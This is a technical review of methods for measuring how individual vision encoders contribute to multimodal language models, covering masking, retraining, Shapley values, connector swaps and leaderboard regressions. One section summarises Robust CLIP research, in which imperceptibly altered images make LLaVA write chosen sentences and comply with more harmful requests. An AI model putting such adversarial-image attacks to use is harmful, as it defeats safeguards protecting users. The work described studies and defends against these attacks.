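To take an extreme case of this redundancy, suppose a model scores 40 without useful image features, and encoders A and B supply exactly the same information. Either encoder alone raises the score to 60, and so do both together. Each encoder then has the highest possible Capacity, 60 ÷ 60 = 1, and a Necessity of zero. A developer who looked only at Necessity might remove both, which would lower the score to 40.

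Redundancy also explains why the two encoders with the highest Capacity don't make the best pair. ConvNeXt with EVA-02 scores 61.77, half a point less than ConvNeXt with CLIP, although EVA-02 alone beats CLIP alone by 3 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from text and charts:

| | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 64.81 | 54.79 | 40.68 | 57.07 |
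| EVA-02 alone | 63.99 | 53.43 | 51.99 | 59.90 |
| ConvNeXt alone | 64.93 | 54.63 | 66.27 | 59.37 |
| ConvNeXt with CLIP | 65.37 | 55.02 | 67.25 | 61.50 |
| ConvNeXt with EVA-02 | 65.06 | 54.72 | 66.39 | 60.93 |

ConvNeXt reads text much better than EVA-02 or CLIP, so EVA-02's reading advantage over CLIP adds little when ConvNeXt is present. This explains why EVA-02 loses its lead. It is less certain that CLIP is the better partner for ConvNeXt, because a half-point difference between two single runs could be noise. CLIP's weakness at reading may be partly due to resolution, since it receives images at 448 pixels and the other four encoders receive them at 1,024.

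The team also proposes an explanation based on effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an encoder's features vary. CLIP's effective rank rises from 54.8 alone to an average of 64.7 in pairs, the only clear rise among the five encoders. Effective rank and score have a correlation of 0.89 among the single encoders, but with only five points the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.99. ConvNeXt's effective rank also falls by half in the full set, from 54.0 to 27.5, yet the full set has the highest score. The team calls its rule for choosing pairs a description of these five encoders.

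### Switching off an encoder in a finished model

A much cheaper test is to disable an encoder after training. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, did this with eight models, including Eagle-X5. They replaced an encoder's output with zeros, which they call masking, and ran the benchmarks again without further training. Their measure, the conditional utilization rate, is the fraction of the full model's accuracy that masking removes:

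CUR = (accuracy of full model − accuracy with encoder masked) ÷ accuracy of full model

For Eagle-X5, masking and retraining give these losses, in points:

| Encoder removed | Loss after masking | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Pix2Struct | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CLIP | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SAM | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two columns come from different studies with slightly different benchmarks, and the full model scores 64.9 in one and 62.5 in the other, so small differences between the columns mean little. The change in the top-ranked encoder is too large to dismiss for that reason. EVA-02 matters most under masking, with a CUR of 12 per cent, but after retraining it ties for second place, with a loss of only 1 point. The 2026 team also compared the two methods directly and found a different top encoder with each.

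Masking and retraining can give different results because masking measures how much the finished model relies on an encoder, while retraining measures how replaceable that encoder is. Suppose a model with two identical encoders, A and B, scores 60 and happens to have learned to use only A. Masking A would lower the score to 40, and masking B would change nothing. If a developer removed A and repeated the training, the model would learn to use B and score 60 again.

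Statisticians make the same distinction for the inputs of a prediction model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a model's reliance on an input as its error when that input is scrambled, divided by its normal error. They contrast this with fitting a model twice, with and without the input, and comparing the errors. The second method produces two different models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the input.

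Reliance is more relevant to someone investigating why a particular Eagle-X5 model misreads a sign, because it concerns that model's existing weights. A developer deciding which encoders to include in the next model needs to know each encoder's replaceability. Masking would make EVA-02 look indispensable to that developer, although a model retrained without it loses only about a point.

### What zeros do to a model

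Masking isn't a clean measure of reliance either. A finished model has never received a block of zeros from an encoder, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing.

Eagle-X4 8B Plus, a related model with four encoders, is an extreme example. It averages 67.7 with all four working. When Wang and colleagues masked only EVA-02, the average fell to 19.6, lower than the 28.9 it scored with all four masked. Three working encoders can't contain less information than none, so the zeros in EVA-02's place must have disrupted the model's use of the other three.

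The choice of replacement also matters. In a second test, Wang and colleagues left only EVA-02 working in this model and filled the other encoders' places either with zeros or with an average of their features:

| Eagle-X4 8B Plus | General questions (MMBench) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|
| All four encoders | 71.4 | 66.3 |
| EVA-02 only, others zero | 62.3 | 10.7 |
| EVA-02 only, others averaged | 69.8 | 66.0 |

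The model appears to depend on the other encoders to read text when their features are replaced with zeros, but hardly at all when they are replaced with averages. Wang and colleagues take the second result as strong evidence of redundancy, but their description does not specify what they averaged over. If they averaged the features of the same image, the replacement would still carry some information about that image, so the encoders would not really have been removed.

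Scrambling, as Fisher and colleagues define it, is an alternative to both. Scrambling an encoder would mean giving the model that encoder's features from another image. The features would look normal but be unrelated to the question. Its own drawback is that one encoder might show a dog while the others show a bench, and the model would not have been trained on such conflicts.

Masking can even improve a score. In Cambrian-1 8B, another model with four encoders, masking SigLIP raised the vision-centric average from 56.7 to 65.8. Wang and colleagues call SigLIP detrimental on these tasks and say it probably introduces conflicting signals. The finished model does answer these questions better without SigLIP, but a newly trained model might learn to use it well.

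The same study reports that larger models rely on their encoders more unevenly. The gap between the highest and lowest CUR grew from 22 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 to 26 in the 8-billion and 28 in the 13-billion version. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have more redundant encoders. Masking ConvNeXt removes 24 per cent of the accuracy in both smaller versions and 30 per cent in the largest, so reliance on it is heavier only in the largest. Because the models weren't retrained without ConvNeXt, these figures can't show whether the other encoders could have taken its place.

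Two retrained versions of Eagle-X5 did worse than their masked counterparts, even though retraining gives a model the chance to adapt to having fewer encoders. Eagle-X5 averaged 64.7 with SAM masked but 62.1 when retrained without it, and with only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt it averaged 62.5 masked and 61.0 retrained. With only EVA-02, the retrained model did better, averaging 51.6 against 46.5 for the masked one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more when it trains with more encoders, but variation between runs could explain part of the gap. On knowledge questions, the retrained model with four encoders scored 49.3 and the one with two scored 52.4, and there is no obvious reason why removing two more encoders should help. Necessity also compares separately trained models, so it has the same noise.

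### CLIP and SAM, with EVA-02 always present

The 31 scores contain many small factorial tables. In this one, EVA-02 is always present and CLIP and SAM are each present or absent:

| | Without SAM | With SAM | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CLIP | 57.32 | 57.93 | 57.63 |
| With CLIP | 58.87 | 58.48 | 58.68 |
| Column mean | 58.10 | 58.21 | 58.15 |

CLIP adds 1.55 points without SAM and 0.55 with it, or 1.05 on average. SAM adds 0.61 points without CLIP and subtracts 0.39 with it, so its average effect is only 0.11. The interaction, as the difference between CLIP's two gains, is

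(58.48 − 57.93) − (58.87 − 57.32) = −1.00

A negative interaction is expected when two encoders are redundant, because the second repeats some of what the first supplies. The variance-share formulas attribute 81 per cent of the variation among the four scores to CLIP, 1 per cent to SAM, and 18 per cent to interaction and noise combined.

Four single runs are weak evidence for an interaction of 1 point. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error would be 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, as large as the estimate. About three quarters of the interaction also comes from the vision-centric group alone. But the full set of scores allows the same calculation with other companions in place of EVA-02:

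| Encoders always present | CLIP's gain without SAM | CLIP's gain with SAM | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 1.55 | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.21 | −0.77 |
| Pix2Struct | 7.34 | 3.19 | −4.15 |
| ConvNeXt, EVA-02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct | 0.76 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Pix2Struct, EVA-02 | 0.35 | 0.53 | +0.18 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

The interaction is negative in six of the seven rows, which is stronger evidence of some overlap between CLIP and SAM than the first row alone. It is largest alongside Pix2Struct, the weakest of the other three encoders, and disappears when all three are present, probably because they already provide most of what CLIP and SAM have in common. CLIP's gain ranges from −0.15 to 7.34 points across the table, so a single number can't describe its contribution.

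### Averaging over every order

Capacity and Necessity are the two ends of this range. Capacity reflects what an encoder does when it comes first, and Necessity what it adds when it comes last. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of sharing out the gains of cooperation, averages over everything in between:

Shapley value of an encoder = average, over all orders of adding the encoders, of the rise in score when this encoder joins

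An encoder's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across all the orders in which the encoders can join. Five encoders can join in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The same average, taken over two components, gave the opening section's split of an 8-point gap into 6 points for the encoder and 2 for the backbone. In the invented case of identical encoders A and B, whichever joins first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 10.

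*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods for explaining predictions by how they remove an input, which output they examine and how they summarise the results. Setting an input to zero and training a separate model without it are two ways of removing it. Taking away one input, including only one, and computing Shapley values are three ways of summarising. The method of removal and the summary are independent choices, so one could also compute Shapley values from masked models, but they would describe how much an already trained model relies on each input.

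A Shapley value also requires a score for the empty set, because a given encoder comes first in 24 of the 120 orders. The team trained no model without an encoder, and such a model isn't a vision-language model in the usual sense. Zero isn't a sensible substitute, because a language model can score above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Eagle-X5 averages 32.5 with all five encoders masked, but the masking was applied after training, so the model received unfamiliar input. A backbone trained on the same questions without images would probably score higher, because it could learn which answers are common, much as the question-only network of Zhang and colleagues did.

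The 31 retrained scores give the following results for three possible empty-set scores, of which 40 is simply a guess for a backbone trained without images:

| Share of total Shapley value | Empty set = 0 | Empty set = 32.5 | Empty set = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| EVA-02 | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| CLIP | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Pix2Struct | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| SAM | 14% | 8% | 5% |

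Raising the empty-set score by 10 points lowers each of the five encoders' Shapley values by 2 points. Their order and the point gaps between them therefore stay the same, with ConvNeXt 2.7 points ahead of EVA-02 in every column. Their percentage shares change, and SAM's falls by nearly two thirds between the first column and the last. A claim that an encoder contributes a given percentage of performance therefore depends on the empty-set score, which would take one extra training run to measure.

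Shapley values are also less noisy than Necessity, because they use all 31 runs instead of two. If every run has the same standard deviation and the baseline is fixed, the standard error is 0.42 times that standard deviation for a Shapley value and 1.41 times for Necessity. But CLIP leads Pix2Struct by only 0.1 points, which is too little to tell which ranks higher.

That order also depends on counting each encoder's gain when it is added first, to the empty set. If we average only the gains from adding an encoder to at least one other, ConvNeXt adds 4.6 points, EVA-02 2.2, Pix2Struct 2.0, CLIP 1.7 and SAM 0.2. Pix2Struct moves above CLIP because its poor score alone no longer counts against it. These averages no longer add up to the total gain, but they may be more useful to a developer who already has one encoder and is considering another.

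## Encoder swaps with and without a retrained connector

When researchers remove one of a model's encoders and retrain the model, the connector can adapt to the remaining encoders. When they replace an encoder, they usually have to train a new connector too, so two parts change at once. The measured effect of the encoder then also depends on how well they trained the new connector.

### Why the old connector no longer works

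The first layer of a connector multiplies each image vector by a matrix that accepts vectors of only one width. Across the 70 encoders that Yang and colleagues tested, the vectors range in width from 384 to 4,608 numbers.

Encoders of equal width still differ in what each number represents. Suppose encoder P gives two numbers for each square of the image, the first high for dogs and the second high for benches, and encoder Q gives the same two numbers in reverse order. Both provide the same information, but a connector trained for P would pass Q's dogs to the language backbone as benches. More generally, if Q's features are P's features z multiplied by an invertible matrix R, P's connector W turns them into W·R·z instead of W·z. A new connector W·R⁻¹ would give

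(W·R⁻¹)·(R·z) = W·z

which is exactly what the backbone received before the swap. A two-layer connector can make the same correction in its first layer.

An encoder swap can therefore have two different effects on a score. If S(Q, c_P) is the score of encoder Q with the connector trained for P, then

refitted effect = S(Q, c_Q) − S(P, c_P)

fixed effect = S(Q, c_P) − S(P, c_P)

In the example with dogs and benches, the refitted effect is zero and the fixed effect is a large loss. A developer building a new model needs the refitted effect, while the fixed effect is the relevant one for replacing the encoder in a finished model without further training. Most encoder comparisons, including the 210-model grid, measure the refitted effect, usually with the backbone retrained along with the connector.

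### The same budget for every connector

The measured effect of swapping the encoder and retraining the connector depends on how much training the connector gets. Yang and colleagues trained each connector alone for about 545 steps (558,000 image-caption pairs in batches of 1,024), then together with the backbone for about 2,600 more. The connector's first layer has 12 times as many weights for the widest encoder as for the narrowest, but they trained both connectors for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

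Suppose each encoder has a best possible score, which it would reach with a perfectly fitted connector, and a shortfall because real training stops earlier. Then

measured gap = (best of Q − best of P) − (shortfall of Q − shortfall of P)

If encoder Q could reach 88 and encoder P could reach 86, Q is better by 2 points. But if Q's connector loses 5 of those points and P's loses 1, the experiment gives 83 for Q and 85 for P, which reverses the ranking.

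A badly fitted connector might also explain why the SigLIP2 encoder did well with Qwen2.5 at 512 pixels but collapsed with Qwen3 and SmolLM2, the strangest result in the grid. Retraining those last two models with a lower connector learning rate would test this with little compute.

### Robust CLIP: keeping the old connector

To keep the old connector, researchers need a new encoder whose features stay close to the old one's. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) built such encoders to protect vision-language models from adversarial images. An attacker can make a model write a chosen sentence by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Schlarmann and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 with six target sentences and 25 images for each, changing no pixel value by more than 2/255 of its range. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded all 150 times.

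An earlier method, TeCoA (2023), fine-tuned CLIP to match altered ImageNet photographs with the names of the objects they showed. TeCoA compares image and text vectors only by the angle between them, so fine-tuning can change the vectors' lengths freely. LLaVA's connector receives the vectors at their full length, so these changes can disrupt it. Training on ImageNet's class names can also distort the features of everything else. Schlarmann and colleagues say that retraining the connector could fix the length problem, but that the distortion has no easy fix.

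Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. For an image x, it minimises

L(x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_CLIP(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder being fine-tuned, φ_CLIP is the original, and z is any version of x with no pixel changed by more than a limit ε. Even for the most damaging z, the new features have to stay close to CLIP's features for the clean image. As the loss approaches zero, the features of clean images approach the original ones too, and the old connector should keep working. However, this loss applies to CLIP's single summary vector for the whole image. LLaVA uses the vectors for separate squares, which the loss constrains only indirectly.

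Schlarmann and colleagues then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B without changing its connector or backbone. These are the results on clean images, with each encoder's own accuracy at classifying photographs:

| Encoder (limit ε in training) | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on 13 other datasets | LLaVA's POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 84.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 80.8 |
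| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 60.0 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 72.2 |

With ε at 2/255, the fixed effect on POPE is −3.7 points for FARE and −8.6 for TeCoA. Even FARE's drop is larger than the whole spread among the encoders in LLaVA-MORE, where every encoder had its own connector. Yet TeCoA at 2/255 is the best ImageNet classifier of the five, so an encoder can classify images better and still lower the full model's POPE score.

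POPE falls almost in a straight line with accuracy on the 13 other datasets, by about two thirds of a point for each point of accuracy lost. This suggests that the changed vector lengths are not TeCoA's main problem on POPE, because the classification test compares only angles. FARE at 4/255 and TeCoA at 2/255 are nearly level on both measures, although only TeCoA leaves the lengths free. (On COCO captions TeCoA is further behind, at 98.4 compared with 102.4, so the lengths may matter more there.)

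The straight line doesn't show whether the encoders lost information or only moved it to different coordinates. The classification test relies on CLIP's original text encoder, which stayed fixed just as LLaVA's connector did, so moving the features would lower both scores. Researchers could still test this by freezing LLaVA's backbone and retraining only the connector for each of the five encoders, including the original CLIP as a control for the extra training. If TeCoA's POPE score returned to about 84, most of the drop would have come from the mismatch with the old connector. If it stayed near 76, the encoder would probably have lost information about which objects are present.

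The lower POPE scores may mostly reflect missed objects, although Schlarmann and colleagues describe them as more hallucination. TeCoA at 4/255 lowers F1 by 12.4 points on the adversarial split, 12.1 on the popular split and 12.6 on the random split. Additional false "yes" answers would probably be most common on the adversarial split, which asks about plausible absent objects. Missed objects would lower all three scores by about the same amount, because the splits share the questions whose correct answer is "yes". Separate precision and recall figures would show which kind of error caused the drop.

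The effect of swapping the encoder without retraining the connector also depends on the rest of the model. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5 but has a different connector and backbone. Swapping in FARE at 2/255 lowers LLaVA's average over four captioning and question-answering benchmarks from 76.2 to 71.1, but lowers OpenFlamingo's only from 53.0 to 51.4.

On safety, the effect of the swap depends on the image. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with an ordinary image or one optimised to make it comply:

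| Harmful requests that succeeded, out of 40 | CLIP | FARE (4/255) | TeCoA (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Altered by up to 16/255 | 24 | 15 | 14 |
| Altered by up to 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The encoder makes practically no difference with ordinary images. When images are strongly altered, either robust encoder prevents about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Schlarmann and colleagues call this result preliminary because a better attack might get past the robust encoders.

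Later work has continued to make CLIP itself more robust. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting by avoiding the text encoder, but its own method again uses text to guide fine-tuning. The method aims to make CLIP more robust in zero-shot classification, where it chooses among class names without training on the dataset. An encoder that does well at this task might still not fit a connector that wasn't retrained for it, as TeCoA's results in LLaVA suggest.

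### BRAVE: one type of connector for eight encoders

*BRAVE* (Kar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight encoders using a Q-Former, a connector with 110 million parameters that condenses the image vectors into a fixed number, here 32. The backbone therefore received the same number of vectors from every encoder, unlike in the 210-model grid. Kar and colleagues first trained only the Q-Former, keeping the encoder and the backbone (FlanT5-XL, a language model with about 3 billion parameters) frozen. They trained it on 100 million image-text pairs, about 180 times as many as in LLaVA's alignment stage.

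For captions, they then fine-tuned only the Q-Former. For questions, they fine-tuned the backbone as well.

| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr), backbone frozen | VQAv2 questions, backbone trained |
|---|---|---|
| SILC-G/16 | 141.1 | 77.0 |
| EVA-CLIP-g | 140.9 | 77.0 |
| ViT-e | 137.8 | 75.6 |
| ViT-G | 133.8 | 74.2 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 133.0 | 74.4 |
| SigLIP-G/14 | 133.0 | 74.7 |
| OpenCLIP-G | 128.3 | 73.3 |
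| DINOv2-L/14 | 127.6 | 71.3 |

The two columns rank the encoders in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Letting the backbone adapt therefore seems to change the ranking little, although the tasks also differ between the columns. All eight models use the same type of connector and the same training budget, so the table can't show whether the ranking depends on either.

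Training the backbone raises the scores. Kar and colleagues combined five of the encoders in one model, also called BRAVE. Freezing its backbone for question answering lowered its VQAv2 score from 81.8 to 78.6 and its OKVQA score from 65.7 to 57.5. The 8.2-point drop on OKVQA is nearly twice the 4.4-point gap between the best and worst single encoders.

BRAVE scores 87.6 on POPE, compared with 85.9 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Kar and colleagues take BRAVE's results as confirmation that using several encoders can reduce hallucination. But the two models also differ in backbone, connector and training data, and the comparison doesn't include a single-encoder version of BRAVE. BRAVE's backbone was also fine-tuned, so the score doesn't come from training the connector alone.

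### Changing the type of connector

Kar and colleagues also compared two connectors for the same five encoders and language model. One was a set of five separate Q-Formers, and the other was a single shared module with about a fifth as many trainable parameters.

| | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Q-Formers | 140.9 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 50.6 |
| One shared module | 145.2 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 51.5 |

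The smaller connector does better on all four benchmarks, by about 1 point on the questions. Laurençon and colleagues found larger differences between cross-attention and the autoregressive design, and which one did better depended on whether the pretrained networks were also trained. Neither comparison includes a hallucination benchmark, so they don't measure how much the type of connector alone can change POPE or CHAIR scores.

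### Predicting an encoder's score before full training

If researchers could predict the finished model's score without training a connector, the connector would be less likely to be responsible for the ranking. Yang and colleagues tested several predictors against the average scores of their 210 models. The figures are rank correlations over the 70 encoders:

| Predictor | What needs training first | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 |
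|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector training loss | the connector | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Alignment and correspondence | the connector, and some full models | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Alignment probing | a simple mapping between images and text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour image classification | nothing | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL | nothing | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Connector training loss measures how badly the model predicts captions at the end of connector training. It predicts the final ranking worse than a simple image classifier that ignores the language model. Connector fit may still matter, because Yang and colleagues limited the training to match the computation of the other methods and used the loss from the last step, which is noisy.

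An earlier study found a much stronger relationship. Yang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs*, tested 15 encoder settings with Vicuna-7B. After the alignment stage, they computed an alignment score A, the average log-probability of the correct caption tokens for 100 images. This is essentially the caption loss with its sign reversed. Their correspondence score C measures how often an encoder's features match the same point on two objects, such as the ears of two cats. They then fitted

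performance = w₀ + w₁A + w₂C + w₃A² + w₄AC + w₅C²

On four general benchmarks, none of them POPE, the formula explained 94 per cent of the variance on average. This overstates the evidence, because five terms fitted to 15 points would explain 5/14, or 36 per cent, by chance alone. Random scores in the same study explained up to 37 per cent. Adjusting for the number of terms lowers the 94 per cent to about 91. Without C, the adjusted figure is 90 per cent, so nearly all the predictive power comes from A, the score that depends on a trained connector.

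The two studies may disagree because they include different encoders. Six of the 15 settings use image-generation models as encoders, and a few very different groups of encoders can produce a strong correlation even if the score can't rank similar ones. The longer connector training in the 2024 study may also explain part of the disagreement.

A high alignment score could mean that the encoder supplies better information or that its connector was easier to fit. Yang, Zhai and colleagues kept the encoder frozen because an encoder that changes during training can take over part of the connector's work, which would make the score even harder to interpret.

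Alignment probing has a similar limitation. It trains a linear mapping between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, then tests whether the mapping matches images to their captions. The mapping is itself a small connector, though trained with a different objective.

RAVEL, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced with the grid, needs no connector. It starts with 1,000 images and their captions. For each image, it finds the 100 most similar images according to the encoder, and for the image's caption, the 100 most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average overlap:

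RAVEL score = average of (neighbours that appear in both lists ÷ 100)

If 40 of the 100 images nearest to a beach photograph have captions among the 100 nearest to the photograph's own caption, that photograph contributes 0.40. If the two lists were unrelated, they would overlap by about 0.10.

Before comparing features, RAVEL rescales them so that a few directions with large variation don't dominate. This step alone raises the average rank correlation from 0.19 to 0.78, and comparing images square by square raises it to 0.85. Rotating an encoder's coordinates would not change which images are neighbours, so rotation doesn't affect RAVEL, although it is one of the main differences between encoders that make a new connector necessary.

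RAVEL's high correlations make it unlikely that chance differences in connector training determined most of the ranking, but they don't rule out a systematic effect of the training budget. Encoders that group images much as the language model groups captions may need less connector training. RAVEL would then predict which encoders do well after a short training run, and the others might do as well with longer training. The correlations also use scores averaged over 11 benchmarks and a very mixed pool of encoders, so they are weak evidence of which of two strong encoders will hallucinate less.

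### Recognition that gets lost after the encoder

*Blinded by Language* compares multimodal models with the vision encoders inside them. On recognition tasks such as naming objects, the full models are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate than their encoders. They do better on counting and on relations between objects, where the language model can help.

The loss on recognition suggests that a model can score low even when the encoder's features contain the answer, because the connector might discard the relevant information or the backbone might fail to use it. The paper also notes that in these tests a full model has to write its answer as free text, so it can lose points for a wrong format or for not following the instruction, even if it recognised the object.

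Training the same type of simple classifier on the encoder's output and on the connector's output would help separate these explanations. If accuracy were lower on the connector's output, the connector would be losing information or making it harder to extract. If both classifiers did well but the written answers were still wrong, the problem would be in the backbone or the answer format.

### Varying the connector's training

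Researchers can check an encoder ranking directly by varying the connector's training for each encoder-backbone pair. With six encoders and one backbone, they could try three learning rates (0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003) and three amounts of alignment data (140,000, 558,000 and 2.2 million pairs) in 54 short runs. For each encoder and amount of data, they would choose the learning rate with the lowest loss on held-out captions, because choosing by POPE score would favour runs that scored well by chance. They would then instruction-tune the 18 selected models on the same data, using several random seeds for each.

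For the invented encoders P and Q, the results might look like this:

| POPE accuracy | 140,000 pairs | 558,000 pairs | 2.2 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Encoder Q | 79 | 83 | 87 |

With the usual 558,000 pairs, P leads by 2 points, but with four times as much data, Q leads by 1. P is still the better choice for a developer limited to the usual budget. But a researcher who reported only the middle column would wrongly conclude that Q's features were worse for recognising objects. If P had kept its lead at every budget, with a learning rate chosen separately for each encoder, that would be much stronger evidence that the lead came from the encoder.

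## Regression over public leaderboards

Given enough models, a regression over public leaderboard scores could in principle estimate what each component adds, without the new training runs that controlled experiments require. Developers have already released more than 200 vision-language models, and many have scores on the same benchmarks. The main difficulty is that developers choose a model's encoder, backbone and training data together, so these tend to vary together across models.

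### What the table records

One large source of scores is OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard*, which covers open models and publicly accessible commercial models. For each model, it lists a single parameter count, the language model, the vision model, whether the model is open source, and whether the entry is verified. It doesn't give separate sizes for the encoder and backbone. It also has no columns for the connector, training data, input resolution or release date, so a researcher would have to collect these from papers.

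Two of the 15 main benchmarks measure hallucination, and none measures safety. For POPE, OpenCompass reports F1 averaged over the three splits, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67. HallusionBench pairs the same question with an original image and an altered one. One of its three scores counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly for every version of the image. The default ranking averages eight benchmarks, including HallusionBench but not POPE. A model missing even one of the eight scores gets no average, so a regression on the average would exclude it.

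The leaderboard is still running, according to OpenCompass' page on Hugging Face. Its scores come from OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit*, a testing toolkit that supports more than 200 models. In August 2025, OpenCompass changed how the toolkit extracts multiple-choice answers, which raised scores slightly. A month later, it improved how the toolkit handles models that write out their reasoning before answering. If older entries keep their old scores, part of the apparent gain from a newer encoder could come from newer testing software. The toolkit also uses the same prompt for every model by default, which can lower the score of a model trained with a different prompt.

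### The regression equation

With the missing details filled in, a regression for model i could be

score_i = β₀ + β_encoder + β_size × log₂(N_i) + β_connector + β_date × t_i + u_developer + error_i

N_i is the number of parameters in the backbone and t_i is the release date in years. Each family of encoders has its own β_encoder, the number of points it adds compared with a reference such as CLIP. Each type of connector has its own β_connector. Because the size term is logarithmic, doubling the backbone's size adds β_size points, whether from 2 to 4 billion parameters or from 20 to 40 billion. The date term captures general progress, such as better training methods that spread through the field.

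The grouping factor u_developer allows all of one developer's models to score above or below what their components predict. Researchers usually treat it as a random effect, and a regression that combines random effects with ordinary coefficients is called a mixed model.

The equation assumes that an encoder adds the same number of points with every backbone. In the 210-model grid, replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 added between 0.8 and 18.3 points on POPE, depending on the backbone. A regression can include terms for such interactions, but estimating them requires many pairings of encoder and backbone.

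### Predicting 19,000 scores

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, tested 108 models on 176 datasets from 36 benchmarks. Their method predicts some scores from others to save computing time, and one version of it also estimates the encoder's influence.

The method, probabilistic matrix factorisation, describes each model m by a list of about ten numbers, U_m, and each dataset n by a list of the same length, V_n. It predicts a score by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results:

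predicted score = U_m · V_n

The method fits the numbers to reproduce the known scores, and nobody decides what each number means. One number might end up tracking how well a model reads text, and the corresponding number for datasets would be large for those that require reading.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues hid a random 20 per cent of the scores and predicted them with a typical error of 7.3 points on accuracy, compared with 16.1 for a simple prediction from the averages for the model, the dataset and the whole table. With 90 per cent hidden, the errors were 15.3 and 17.4 points. With 95 per cent hidden, the simple prediction was more accurate.

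They then added a profile H_m of each model, containing its backbone size, encoder type and family:

U'_m = U_m + H_m Y

Y contains a list of numbers for each property in the profile, so models with the same encoder share that encoder's list. When 90 per cent of the scores were hidden, adding model and dataset profiles to an extended version of the method reduced the typical error on accuracy from 16.1 to 14.5 points, mostly because of the model profiles. When only 20 per cent were hidden, adding the profiles raised the error slightly, from 8.1 to 8.7 points. A model's profile helps when little else is known about the model, but its other scores are more informative than its profile.

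To estimate an encoder's influence on a dataset, Zhao, Xu and colleagues multiplied the encoder's list in Y by the dataset's list. They report that CLIP and DINO improve scores on a few datasets, while SigLIP, NFNet (an older type of image network) and "ViT" are less effective. But in controlled comparisons, SigLIP and SigLIP2 usually did at least as well as CLIP, and DINOv2 used alone usually did worse than both.

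### Which models have which encoder

The list of 108 models suggests why the results differ. In it, 63 models belong to Prismatic, a collection built to compare design choices.

| Encoder label | Models | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 47 | Prismatic (33), LLaVA, InternLM-XComposer, LLaMA-Adapter |
| ViT | 16 | BLIP, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, Qwen-VL, Prismatic (1) |
| SigLIP alone | 13 | Prismatic |
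| DINOv2 alone | 1 | Prismatic |
| DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP | 15 | Prismatic |
| CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt | 4 | Cambrian-1 |
| NFNet | 5 | OpenFlamingo |
| None or unknown | 7 | Fuyu, GPT-4, Gemini |

Only one model uses DINOv2 alone, while 19 combine it with other encoders, so the good result for DINO may come from having more than one encoder. "ViT" is a type of network, and many versions of CLIP are ViTs too. The label covers encoders with very different training, so its coefficient doesn't describe any one of them.

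The NFNet label for OpenFlamingo looks like a mistake. The names of all five OpenFlamingo models include "vitl", for a large ViT, and Schlarmann and colleagues describe OpenFlamingo as using the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5. If the label is wrong, the estimate for NFNet compares CLIP in OpenFlamingo with CLIP in other models, and any difference would come from other parts of OpenFlamingo or from its training.

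### Factors behind the benchmarks

A regression on hallucination benchmark scores may also reflect abilities unrelated to hallucination. In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the abilities that different benchmarks measure. They fine-tuned four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl) on each of 23 tasks, then tested every fine-tuned version and the four original models on 29 tasks, which gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 scores.

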